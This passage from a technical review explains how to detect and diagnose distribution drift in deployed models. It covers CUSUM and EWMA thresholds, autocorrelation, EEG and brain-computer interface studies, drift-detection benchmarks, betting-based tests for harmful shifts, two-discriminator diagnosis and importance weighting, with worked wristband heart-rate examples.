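The operator can therefore start from the number of false alarms they can tolerate, and find the threshold that produces it. The next step is to work out the detection delay for the smallest change worth acting on. For a one-sided CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5, a standard approximation gives these results for independent normal data, where the change is a rise of one standard deviation:

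| Threshold h | Observations between false alarms | False alarms at one reading a minute | Mean delay in observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 12 a day | 6 |
| 4 | 340 | 4 a day | 8 |
| 5 | 930 | 1.5 a day | 10 |
| 6 | 2,600 | 0.6 a day | 12 |
| 8.8 | 43,000 | 1 a month | 18 |

Raising the threshold by one unit adds two observations to the delay but multiplies the time between false alarms by almost three. The infection in the wristband example, which raised heart rate by one standard deviation, is a change of this size. If the readings from different minutes were independent, the operator could limit false alarms to one a month and still detect the infection in about 18 minutes.

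With a stream of errors, the right threshold depends on the model's normal error rate, which the detector has to estimate as it runs. Ross and colleagues used simulations to find the value of L that gives a chosen false-alarm rate at each error rate. They then fitted a polynomial to the results, so that the detector can recalculate L with little computation after every prediction. At an error rate of 10% and λ = 0.2, L is about 2.15 for one false alarm per 100 observations and 3.36 for one per 400. If the average starts at a typical value, two errors in a row trigger an alarm at the lower threshold, and three at the higher one.

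The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. Ross and colleagues assume that the system discards the classifier and all its old data, so a false alarm erases everything the model has learned. If an alarm only prompts someone to look at a graph, a false one does much less harm. A two-level rule like DDM's is a compromise, because the system can start collecting data at the warning without giving up the current model.

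### Autocorrelation and daily cycles

These calculations assume independent observations, but neighbouring minutes of heart rate are alike, which statisticians call autocorrelation. Suppose each reading has a correlation of φ with the one before, and the correlation fades geometrically with distance. The standard deviation of the EWMA is then larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of

√( (1 + φ(1 − λ)) / (1 − φ(1 − λ)) )

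With φ = 0.9 and λ = 0.2, this factor is 2.5. The average in the earlier example now has a standard deviation of 0.83, so limits of ±1.0 are only 1.2 standard deviations from the mean. When nothing has changed, the average lies outside them 23% of the time, compared with 0.27% for independent data. Widening the limits to three true standard deviations, or ±2.5, restores the 0.27% rate, but after a jump of 2 the average would cross them only if noise pushed it further.

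Daily cycles also cause false alarms. The earlier heart rate averages were 55 beats per minute in sleep and 75 in waking, each with a standard deviation of 10, so falling asleep lowers the average by two standard deviations. A chart centred on the waking average, with limits of ±10, would raise an alarm about four minutes into every night. Centring it on the whole-day average would cause alarms in both states.

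One remedy is to subtract the usual value for that time of day from each reading, although a late night would then look like a change. Another is to chart one value per night, such as the average sleeping heart rate. This removes the daily cycle and much of the autocorrelation, but detecting a change then takes at least one night, and the operator has few values for learning what is normal.

For autocorrelated data, setting the threshold by experiment is safer than using a formula. The operator can replay stable recordings in their original order and raise the threshold until false alarms are rare enough, then add an artificial change to the same recordings to measure the detection delay. However, checking a rate of one false alarm a month requires many months of stable data.

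### Charting forecast errors

A different way to handle autocorrelation is to predict each observation from the previous ones and chart the prediction error. The simplest forecast is the previous EWMA:

e_t = x_t − z_{t−1}

If the forecast is good, the errors are almost independent even when the observations are not, so ordinary limits work again. But the forecast also adapts to slow drift. When the mean rises by s per observation, the error levels off at s/λ, because the forecast is then rising as fast as the data.

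For the ramp of 0.02 and λ = 0.2, the forecast error settles at 0.1. In the original example with independent observations, this error has a standard deviation of 1.05, so limits of three standard deviations are ±3.16. Without noise, the chart would never raise an alarm, even after 1,000 observations, when the mean has moved by 20 standard deviations. The ramp would have to rise by more than 0.63 per observation to trigger one. With noise, the ramp increases the probability of an alarm at each observation only from 0.27% to 0.28%.

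The operator can detect abrupt changes with the forecast-error chart and slow ones with a second chart, which should compare a moving average with a fixed baseline from a trusted period.

### Two-stage detection in EEG

Raza, Prasad and Li (2014), in *EWMA model based shift-detection methods for detecting covariate shifts in non-stationary environments*, used forecast errors to detect changes in electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. For a single signal, their method raises a first alarm when

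x_t < z_{t−1} − L σ̂_{t−1} or x_t > z_{t−1} + L σ̂_{t−1}

where σ̂ is a running estimate of the standard deviation of the forecast error. Despite its name, this EWMA detector charts the new observation against limits centred on the previous average, which is the same as charting the forecast error. It can therefore miss the slow ramp. The statistical model behind it has no fixed mean, so it treats slow wandering as normal.

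The second stage checks each alarm. It waits for a few more observations, then uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distributions before and after the alarm. If they don't differ significantly, it discards the alarm. On a synthetic stream with a jump of two standard deviations, the check removed the false positives (0.05%) but added a delay of 10 observations. On another stream with nine shifts, it removed the false positives but missed one shift.

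For several signals at once, Raza and colleagues charted a different quantity. They computed a vector z_t of moving averages, one for each signal, and combined them into

T² = z_t′ Σ_z⁻¹ z_t

where Σ_z is the covariance matrix of the averages and the signals have a normal mean of zero. This statistic measures how far the averages themselves have moved, so it would eventually detect a slow ramp. It also takes account of correlation between signals, which separate charts ignore. The second stage in this version is Hotelling's T-squared test, which compares the means of two groups of observations on several variables.

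The EEG data came from one healthy man who imagined moving his left hand or right foot. The test sessions were more than three hours after the training sessions. On a single channel, the second stage cut false positives from 0.08% to 0.0002%. On five channels, the five versions of the method had false-positive rates of 26% to 45% and missed 16% to 71% of shifts. On synthetic data with ten variables, false-positive rates were about 5% or lower. The EEG error rates are less certain than the synthetic ones because real EEG has no marked change points. They are probably high partly because the formula for Σ_z assumes independent observations, and EEG is strongly autocorrelated.

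In *Covariate shift estimation based adaptive ensemble learning for handling non-stationarity*, Raza, Rathee and colleagues (2019) later used the detector to decide when to update a brain–computer interface. The detector again charted one-step forecast errors in the first stage, this time on a reduced set of EEG features, and used Hotelling's test in the second. After each confirmed shift, the system added a new classifier to an ensemble, a group of classifiers that vote on each prediction. It trained the new classifier on the original training data plus recent trials with confident pseudo-labels.

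The researchers tested this on two public datasets, each with nine people who imagined moving their left or right hand. For the first dataset, the researchers trained on one day's session and tested on another day's. For the second, they trained on three sessions and tested on two later ones. The second stage reduced the mean number of alarms per person from 10.77 to 5.55 in the first dataset and from 17.55 to 10.33 in the second.

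| Method | Accuracy, first dataset | Accuracy, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Single classifier, updated at detected shifts | 79.01% | 70.72% |
| Ensemble, updated every 10 trials | 80.86% | 74.26% |
| Ensemble, updated at detected shifts | 81.48% | 74.65% |

Detection improved accuracy by only 0.6 and 0.4 points over a fixed schedule, and the first difference was not statistically significant. Using an ensemble instead of a single classifier made a larger difference, 2.5 and 3.9 points. The detector's main benefit was fewer updates. In the first dataset, updating every 10 trials would add about 14 classifiers over the 144 test trials, while the detector added five or six.

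Raza and colleagues describe the changes as covariate shift, but a detector that doesn't use labels cannot confirm this. The accuracy figures are better evidence that the updates were useful.

### Injecting drift into real data

Detectors are hard to compare on real streams because researchers rarely know when the data changed. To address this, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) added artificial changes to seven real datasets, including electricity prices, weather and gas-sensor readings. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduced one change at a random point in the second half of the stream. They tested 14 detectors, with 50 trials for each dataset and type of change.

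The experiment tested four types of change. Dropping every example in which one input exceeded its median produced covariate shift. Randomly dropping examples of one class produced label shift, and relabelling one class as another produced concept drift. Reordering the input features changed both the inputs and their relation to the labels. The classifier was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as new examples arrive. An alarm counted as correct if it came within a set number of observations of the end of the change, ranging from 500 to 2,500 depending on the dataset.

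The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of changes detected). A perfect detector scores 1. The researchers tuned each detector on the other six datasets before testing it on the seventh. Average F1 scores for abrupt changes were as follows:

| Detector | Needs labels | High inputs dropped | Features reordered | One class made rarer | One class relabelled |
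|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | Yes | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | Yes | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ADWIN | Yes | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| DDM | Yes | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| CUSUM | Yes | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EWMA | Yes | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Page-Hinkley | Yes | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| ABCD(X) | No | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SEED and STEPD, which compare the model's recent errors with its earlier ones, were the most consistent detectors. ABCD(X), which monitors only the inputs, detected almost every reordering of the features but none of the changes to the classes. It could not have detected relabelling, which left the inputs unchanged.

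The scores were low partly because real changes were rare. In a stream of 100,000 observations, a detector with one false alarm per 10,000 would raise at least five false alarms before the change. Even if it then detected the change with a single alarm, its precision would be at most 17%. The same problem arises in deployment when the data are stable for long periods.

Gradual changes were harder to detect, even though the scoring window included the transition and so gave the detectors twice as long to respond. When one class was gradually relabelled, SEED detected 59% of the changes, but its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) was only 23%. GMA, another detector that uses a moving average, detected every change, but its precision was 8%. Across all four types of gradual change, no detector that tracked errors had an average precision above 33%.

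### How the model affects the ranking

The second benchmark, by Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, starts from the problem that a detector's score depends on the model whose errors it tracks. The researchers ran three detectors on the same synthetic stream with gradual drift, using three different models. They computed a common score, the mean time ratio:

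MTR = (mean time between false alarms / mean delay) × share of drifts detected

| Model | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 10.4 | 14.2 | 29.6 |
| Hoeffding tree | 8.8 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 7.2 | 22.9 | 14.4 |

DDM scored best with naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, and worst with the Hoeffding tree. It raised a false alarm once every 238,456 observations with naive Bayes and once every 1,408 with the Hoeffding tree. The score is also misleading, since DDM's rare false alarms put it first with naive Bayes even though it missed 70% of the drifts.

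For their main benchmark, Iovine and colleagues therefore tested all the detectors with the same simple model. It divides the input space into a grid and predicts the most common recent class in each cell. They tested 10 detectors on 16 real and synthetic datasets, with nine settings of the model's window length and grid size, and left the detectors at their default settings. Their score multiplies three quantities, each between 0 and 1:

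M₁ = share of drifts detected × (1 − share of alarms that are false) × (1 − delay / maximum delay)

Further alarms for a drift the detector has already found do not count as false. If a detector finds 80% of drifts, half its alarms are false, and its delay is a quarter of the maximum, it scores 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.30.

Detectors again mostly scored lower on datasets with gradual drift than on those with abrupt drift. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN detected the largest share of drifts but was prone to false alarms. Page-Hinkley and DDM had few false alarms but were slow to detect drift. SEED's score varied little with the model's settings, while DDM's varied more.

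Page-Hinkley was among the worst detectors in the benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues, but had competitive overall scores in the one by Iovine and colleagues. The studies used different models, data, settings and scoring rules, so it is hard to identify a single cause for the difference, but the model probably contributed. When Cerqueira and colleagues tested five models on the electricity data with one class relabelled, Page-Hinkley's F1 was between 0.00 and 0.06 with four of them and 0.78 with the fifth. They concluded that the ranking of detectors was largely preserved across models. SEED and STEPD did score well with all five, but the top detector varied by model.

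Khan and Sadaoui tested detectors differently, by retraining a classifier at each alarm and measuring its AUC. Among the detectors that apply control limits to a model's performance, they found the most reliable overall were EWMA and EDDM, which tracks the distance between errors. But EWMA ranked near the bottom in the benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues. Retraining can improve a model even after a false alarm, so a detector can do well on Khan and Sadaoui's test without detecting changes accurately.

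Both main benchmarks used models that kept learning throughout the stream. Such a model can hide gradual drift, as the EWMA forecast can, because it adapts as the data change, so its error rate may hardly rise. To detect slow drift, the operator can also track the errors of a frozen copy of the model. After each confirmed change, the operator needs to freeze a new copy, or the old one's higher error rate will keep triggering alarms.

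## Finding out what changed and whether it does harm

Before acting on a drift alarm, the operator needs to know whether the model has become less accurate, and whether the correct output for a given input has changed or only the mix of inputs. The operator cannot answer either question from the inputs alone without making assumptions about the change.

### What inputs alone cannot show

Suppose the wristband records each minute's heart rate only as low or high, and the two are equally common. In one world, the wearer is asleep at every low reading and awake at every high one. In a second world, it is the reverse. A model that reports sleep for low readings is always right in the first world and always wrong in the second. If the readings are independent, any given sequence of them is equally likely in both worlds. For example, the sequence low, low, high, low has a probability of 1 in 16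 in each.

A monitor that receives only the readings is therefore equally likely to raise an alarm in the two worlds. If it has a 1% chance of a false alarm in the first, it also has only a 1% chance of detecting the failure in the second.

More unlabelled inputs give a more precise estimate of the input distribution but cannot reveal which labelling rule goes with it, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out. Monitoring the model's confidence doesn't help either, because a fixed model computes its confidence from the inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested this in two domains and found that when only P(Y|X) changed, none of the label-free measures changed at all.

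*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that a label-free monitor can detect a change that affects both the inputs and the rule relating them to labels. But the monitor detects only the change in the inputs, so it cannot distinguish this case from pure covariate shift.

An operator without labels for the new data can still estimate accuracy by making assumptions about what changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that an operator can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data only if the old labelled data and the new inputs determine a single P(Y|X). Assuming covariate shift meets this condition, because P(Y|X) is then unchanged. Assuming label shift often meets it too, but the two assumptions can give opposite answers.

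In the firmware example, covariate shift raised the share of low readings to 57.1% and lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 83.3%. If the wearer had instead begun sleeping 13.5 hours a day, label shift would have produced the same share of low readings but raised accuracy to 87.8%. Even an operator who knew that one of these two shifts had happened could not tell from the readings whether accuracy had risen or fallen.

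### Testing for harm with labels

With labels, the operator can test for harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should depend on whether a shift is harmful, not on whether it is a covariate or label shift. Their test compares a model's risk, or expected loss, before and after deployment:

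H₀: R_T ≤ R_S + ε_tol

H₁: R_T > R_S + ε_tol

R_S is the risk on the original (source) distribution, R_T is the risk in use, and ε_tol is the increase in risk the operator will tolerate. The loss can be any bounded quantity, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, a model that started with a 10% error rate can reach 15% before the null hypothesis H₀ becomes false.

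The operator knows neither risk exactly. The method therefore computes an upper confidence bound U_S on the source risk from a held-out labelled sample, and a lower confidence bound L_t on the risk in use, which it updates as labels arrive. It raises an alarm when

L_t > U_S + ε_tol

If U_S is wrong with probability at most δ_S, and L_t is ever wrong with probability at most δ_T, then the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T.

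An ordinary confidence bound does not provide this guarantee, because it is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. If an operator recomputes it after every label, each check is another chance for it to fail. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated sequences of 1,000 observations with an ordinary bound that should fail 10% of the time. Under continuous checking, the share of sequences with at least one failure soon exceeded 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the checks would restore the guarantee, but it would also loosen the bound, so real changes would take longer to detect.

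### How betting controls false alarms

One way to construct a bound that allows continuous checking is to imagine a gambler who bets that the model's error rate is above the tolerated rate m. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, which changes after each label:

W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ(e_t − m))

Here e_t is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the label is known. If the probability of an error is exactly m, the gambler's expected wealth after each bet equals the current wealth, which is the defining property of a martingale. If the probability is lower, the gambler loses on average.

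The probability that this wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, by Ville's inequality. The operator can therefore check the wealth after every prediction, for as long as the model runs, and raise an alarm when it reaches 1/α.

Suppose the tolerated error rate is 15%, α is 5% and λ is 1. The alarm threshold is then 20. Each error multiplies the wealth by 1.85, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.85.

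| Prediction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Wealth | 0.85 | 1.57 | 1.34 | 2.47 | 4.57 | 3.89 | 7.19 | 13.31 | 24.62 |

The alarm comes at the ninth prediction, after six errors. With a true error rate of 30%, the alarm would take roughly 45 predictions on average. The method obtains the bound L_t by running such bets against many candidate error rates at once and taking the lowest rate not yet ruled out.

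Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee assumes independent observations. This matters for personal data because a run of autocorrelated errors could trigger a false alarm even if the long-run error rate is acceptable.

The betting bound also assumes a constant error rate. For a drifting stream, the researchers use a different bound, on the average risk since monitoring began. This average responds slowly to a recent failure because it includes every earlier prediction. A variant starts a new test at every observation and raises an alarm when any of those tests does. It can respond to recent changes but guarantees only a minimum average time between false alarms.

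Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a neural network on clean images of handwritten digits, then gave it distorted ones and set the alarm's tolerance at 10 percentage points. They tried blurring the digit, adding a zigzag line and displacing the digit. Only displacement consistently raised an alarm, although it looks the least harmful to a human. They also added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the heaviest consistently did enough harm to raise an alarm. A detector that responded to any change in the inputs could have raised an alarm for all six distortions.

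### Predicting errors without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts this test for data streams that have no labels after deployment. The method trains a second model to predict, from the input alone, how large the deployed model's error will be. These predictions are often poor, so the method uses them only to flag inputs where the error is probably high. On labelled data from before deployment, it chooses a threshold that catches as many high errors as possible while keeping the share of mistaken flags below 20%. After deployment, it tracks how many inputs it flags.

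Suppose that 12% of predictions in the original data have high errors. The method flags 10% of all inputs, 8% correctly and 2% by mistake. After deployment, it flags 20%. If mistaken flags still make up at most 2% of all inputs, at least 18% of predictions now have high errors. This is more than the original 12%, so the method raises an alarm once the difference is too large to be chance.

The guarantee on false alarms depends on that assumption about mistaken flags. Amoukou and colleagues checked the assumption on their test data and found that it held in only about half the cases. In the others, the share of mistaken flags usually rose by less than one percentage point.

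The researchers created thousands of shifts in four tabular datasets by withholding part of the data in training and reintroducing it later. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method that tracks the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. But the researchers judged each method against a version of itself that used true errors, so the two methods did not have to find exactly the same shifts.

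In a test on US census data, a separate income classifier was trained for each state and evaluated on other states and years. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The simpler method detected only 1% of harmful shifts.

The assumption protects against false alarms but not missed changes. In the fever example, the second model would flag as many inputs as before, so the method would raise no alarm.

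### Adding a few true labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine many pseudo-labels with a few true ones. Another model, or the deployed model itself, supplies the pseudo-labels. In each period, the estimated risk is

R̂ = ηA + (B − ηC)

A is the model's apparent error rate on unlabelled inputs, measured against pseudo-labels. B is its true error rate on the labelled inputs, and C is its apparent error rate on those same inputs. The weight η controls how much the estimate relies on pseudo-labels.

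Suppose η is 1 and the apparent error rate on 1,500 unlabelled inputs is 12%. On 100 labelled inputs, the apparent rate is 11% but the true rate is 20%. The pseudo-labels understate the error by 9 percentage points on the labelled inputs, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 9% = 21%.

This correction makes the estimate right on average however bad the pseudo-labels are, so the limit on false alarms still holds. But the labelled inputs must be a random sample of the inputs the model receives in use. A lender that learns only whether accepted applicants repay does not have such a sample.

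Good pseudo-labels make the estimate less noisy, so the method can raise an alarm earlier. It chooses η from past data to minimise the noise. If the correlation between true and apparent errors is 0.5 and there are 15 unlabelled inputs for each labelled one, the best η reduces the variance by 23%.

Zhang and colleagues used this ratio to monitor an image classifier as they gradually added noise to its inputs. The true risk passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, applied to the labelled inputs alone, raised one at about step 800. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the test.

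In a second test, the researchers monitored a language model as the questions became harder. The risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about 500 and 530. Stronger labelling models gave earlier alarms, but in both tests the benefit over using only the true labels was modest. They allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm, and a lower probability would delay all the alarms.

### A label-free score for brain–computer interfaces

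True labels are especially hard to get from people who use a brain–computer interface at home. When someone with paralysis moves a cursor to browse the web, no one else knows where they meant it to go. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* (Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues, 2024) introduces a score for this situation, called MINDFUL. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of brain activity over the last 60 seconds and the distribution recorded when the decoder worked well. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

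The researchers tested the score on two people with paralysis who used fixed decoders. T11 completed 15 sessions over 142 days, and T5, whose decoder Wilson and colleagues also studied, completed six over 28 days. Both moved a cursor to known targets, so the researchers could measure the decoder's error as the angle between the decoded movement and the direction of the target. A decoder that moved the cursor at random would have an average error of 90 degrees. T11's error averaged 27 degrees in the first three months and 88 degrees after that.

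The score correlated with this error at 0.91 for T11 and 0.59 for T5. Adding the decoder's current and previous outputs to the comparison raised the correlations to 0.93 and 0.72. The score then accounted for about 86% of the variation in T11's error, but only 52% of the variation in T5's.

These results are consistent with the limit on label-free monitoring. In these two people, changes in how neurons responded to intended movement usually also changed the overall pattern of activity, but this need not always happen. If every neuron's preferred direction rotated by 90 degrees and the person moved equally often in all directions, the decoder would send the cursor at a right angle to the intended direction while the overall distribution of activity stayed the same.

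MINDFUL also lacks a tested alarm threshold. The score from brain activity alone reached about 2.75 for T11 but only 0.9 for T5, so a threshold for one person might not suit another. The 60-second windows overlap almost completely, so the thousands of scores amount to far fewer independent measurements. The score could still be useful for deciding when to ask a person to do a short task with known targets, which would provide true labels.

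### Diagnosis with weighted bets

Labels can show harm without immediately showing its cause. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that uses two sets of bets to distinguish concept drift from covariate shift.

The first set needs labels. For each new example, WATCH measures the size of the model's error and ranks it against errors on earlier calibration data. The result is a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration errors that are larger. If the distribution has not changed, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. WATCH bets against this, multiplying its wealth by

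1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. If the new error is larger than 98% of the calibration errors, p is 0.02, and a bet with ε = −1 multiplies the wealth by 1.48. By Ville's inequality, an alarm threshold of 100 limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

The second set of bets uses only the inputs. When it detects a change, WATCH starts applying importance weights to the calibration errors, so that errors on inputs that are now more common count for more. Suppose a hospital's patients become younger, and the model usually makes smaller errors on young patients. WATCH then compares new errors mainly with earlier errors on young patients, and raises no alarm if they are similar. If the new patients are older than any in the calibration data, no weighting can make the comparison fair, and the wealth may grow.

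WATCH diagnoses the change from the two results:

- If only the input bets detect a change, it is a mild covariate shift.
- If only the labelled bets do, it is concept drift.
- If both do, it is an extreme covariate shift.

The last diagnosis can be wrong because concept drift often changes the inputs too, as the infection did in the earlier example. Both sets of bets could detect the infection, and WATCH would then classify it as an extreme covariate shift.

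WATCH detected harmful concept drift quickly in tests on three real datasets. When the probability of ever raising a false alarm was limited to 1%, its mean delay ranged from 116 to 190 observations, compared with 537 to 803 for the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. When the methods instead had to average at least 20,000 observations between false alarms, the delays were much closer, at 102 to 156 for WATCH and 111 to 193 for the other test. WATCH can respond to any change in the pattern of errors that its weights don't explain, while the other test responds only to a rise in average loss.

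Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theory after a review using the language model Claude Opus 5 found a gap. The false-alarm guarantee also requires that each new observation doesn't depend on the order of earlier ones. Their experiments met this condition, but autocorrelated readings such as minute-by-minute heart rate do not.

### Two classifiers and three verdicts

Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, splits a change into two parts that the operator can measure separately. Let Z record whether an example comes from the old or the new data, with equal numbers of each. Then

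I(Z; X,Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y|X)

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity gives about another. The first term on the right, I_x, is how much information the input gives about whether an example is old or new. The second, D, is how much more the label gives once the input is known. Under pure covariate shift, each input has the same label probabilities in both datasets, so D is zero.

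To estimate these terms, the operator trains two classifiers to tell old examples from new ones. One sees only the input, and the other sees the input and the label. If L₁ and L₂ are their average log losses on held-out data, then

I_x = ln 2 − L₁

D = L₁ − L₂

For the changes to the wristband in the first section, the exact values are:

| Change | I_x | D | Accuracy of the old rule (86.7% before) |
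|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (firmware) | 0.015 | 0 | 83.3% |
| Concept drift (fever) | 0 | 0.032 | 66.7% |
| Label shift (four hours' sleep) | 0.009 | 0.010 | 85.8% |

The third row shows why the operator still needs a separate test for harm. Label shift changed P(Y|X), so D is above zero, but accuracy fell by less than one point.

I_x and D add up to at most ln 2, or about 0.693. If the old and new inputs barely overlap, I_x is close to this maximum and D must be close to zero, however much the rule has changed. For example, if the old heart rates are all between 50 and 80 and the new ones are all between 150 and 180, the data contain no evidence about whether the same reading still has the same meaning.

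In *What Changed?* (2026), Oda uses the two measures in a stream monitor with three verdicts. It reports "real" drift when D passes its threshold, and "virtual" drift when only I_x does. When I_x exceeds 90% of its maximum, it reports "incomparable", because a small D is then uninformative. If a change affects both the inputs and the rule, as the infection did, the monitor reports "real" as long as D passes its threshold.

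The estimates depend on the quality of the classifiers. If the input-only classifier is poor, the label may seem informative because it helps identify the input, and D will be too high. If the classifier that also uses the label is poor, D will be too low. The operator must also leave out inputs such as timestamps, which distinguish old data from new even when nothing has changed.

### How well the diagnosis works

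Oda tested the monitor on four kinds of synthetic stream, each 20,000 examples long, with ten runs of each. Two had concept drift, one from a moving threshold (SEA) and the other from a change of logical rule (STAGGER). The third had covariate shift, and the fourth had no change. The comparison included ADWIN, DDM and Page-Hinkley, which tracked errors, and D3, which tracked inputs. The false-alarm rates below pool several kinds of stream.

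| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Missed changes | Delay when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on SEA | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| Page-Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| D3 | 0% | All concept drift | 1,000 |
| WATCH | 20% | 60% on SEA | 34–5,506 |
| Oda's monitor | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

Oda's monitor also gave the correct verdict for every change. WATCH was much faster when the change was large, detecting the STAGGER changes within 34 to 51 examples. But it missed three of five SEA changes, and it raised false alarms on two of five streams with no change at every threshold tried. Oda wrote a new version of WATCH for this comparison, and the scoring did not include its ability to adapt to mild shifts.

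These results come from the winning method's own developer, who tested it on a small set of mostly synthetic streams. With no errors in 40 runs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 9%. The real data came from sensors that classify insects and included five known changes. All five were mixed, with both I_x and D well above zero, so they provide little evidence of how well the monitor separates the two types.

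Oda also compared retraining after every alarm with retraining only after a "real" verdict. Retraining after every alarm raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.7% on SEA and from 60.4% to 86.2% on STAGGER. On the covariate shift stream, it used 2,000 labels to raise accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. Retraining only after a "real" verdict gave the same accuracy on SEA and STAGGER, and used no labels for retraining on the covariate shift stream. The diagnosis therefore saved 2,000 labels but did not raise accuracy. That saving does not account for the labels the monitor needs to calculate D.

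### The effect of late labels

Oda also measured how label delay affects detection. The monitor detected concept drift after 1,300 examples when labels were immediate, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 examples late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 examples late. The delays did not slow detection of covariate shift, because I_x needs no labels.

This difference could make the first result misleading when a change affects both the inputs and the rule. Suppose sleep labels arrive a week late. An infection would raise I_x at once, but D would still reflect labels from before the infection. The monitor might report "virtual" drift for a week before switching to "real", so the operator should treat a "virtual" result as provisional until labels from after the change arrive.

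Missing labels delay detection further. *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams* (Alencar, Weigert Cassales and colleagues, 2026) studies missing and late labels together. If only a random tenth of predictions ever receive labels, the betting test that needed about 45 labelled predictions would have to wait for about 450 predictions and then for the last label to arrive.

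### Choosing a response

Oda recommends retraining for "real" drift, reweighting or recalibrating for "virtual" drift, and collecting new data or resetting the reference data for "incomparable" inputs. The table below adds a test for harm to these recommendations, because a model whose loss is still within tolerance may need no change.

| Diagnosis | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs changed, effect unknown | Input alarm, but no labels from after the change | Get true labels for a random sample of recent inputs |
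| Harmless change of either type | Labels show that the loss is within the tolerance | Keep the model and continue monitoring |
| Harmful covariate shift | Loss above the tolerance, I_x high, D near zero | Reweight the old labelled data, or collect labels for inputs that were rare in training |
| Harmful concept drift, with or without a change in inputs | Loss above the tolerance, D high | Retrain on labels from after the change |
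| Old and new inputs barely overlap | I_x near its maximum, so D is uninformative | Collect labels for the new inputs and start a new reference set; don't assume that the old rule still holds |

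## Choosing which past labelled data to learn from

An operator who retrains a model rarely has enough new labels to train on those alone, so much of the training data has to come from the past. Some of these older examples will mislead the model. The operator can weight each example by how common its input is now, which suits covariate shift, or by how recent it is, which suits concept drift.

### Weighting examples by their inputs

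Suppose the operator has labelled examples from an old distribution with input density p₀(x), and wants a model f with a low expected loss under a new density p₁(x). If ℓ(f(x), y) is the loss on one example, the risk on the new data is

R₁(f) = ∫ p₁(x) E[ℓ(f(x), Y) | x] dx

Multiplying and dividing by p₀(x) turns this into an average over the old distribution:

R₁(f) = ∫ p₀(x) r(x) E[ℓ(f(x), Y) | x] dx = E₀[r(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)]

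Here r(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x) is the importance weight. The operator can estimate this average from n old examples:

R̂₁(f) = (1/n) Σ r(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This is the importance-weighted risk. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, minimising this risk gives the weighted likelihood method that Shimodaira proposed in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*.

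In the firmware example, the share of low heart-rate readings rose from 40% to 57.1%, so each old low reading gets a weight of 1.43 and each old high reading a weight of 0.71. The old rule was wrong for 25% of low readings and 5.6% of high ones. Its weighted error is 16.7% (0.4 × 1.43 × 25% + 0.6 × 0.71 × 5.6%), which is consistent with the true accuracy of 83.3%.

The derivation needs two conditions. First, P(Y|X) must stay the same, because the expected loss at each input comes from old labels. In the fever example, P(Y|X) changed but the mix of inputs did not, so every weight would be 1 and the weighted error would stay at 13.3%, although the true error had risen to 33.3%. Second, the old data must cover every region where new inputs occur, because otherwise some regions would have no old examples to weight.

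Even when both conditions hold, weighting is unnecessary and only makes the estimate noisier if the model has the correct form, which is the case Ge and colleagues studied. Tian (2024) proves in *Lecture 3* that weighting is unnecessary here because the true parameters have the lowest expected log loss at every input, and therefore under any mix of inputs.

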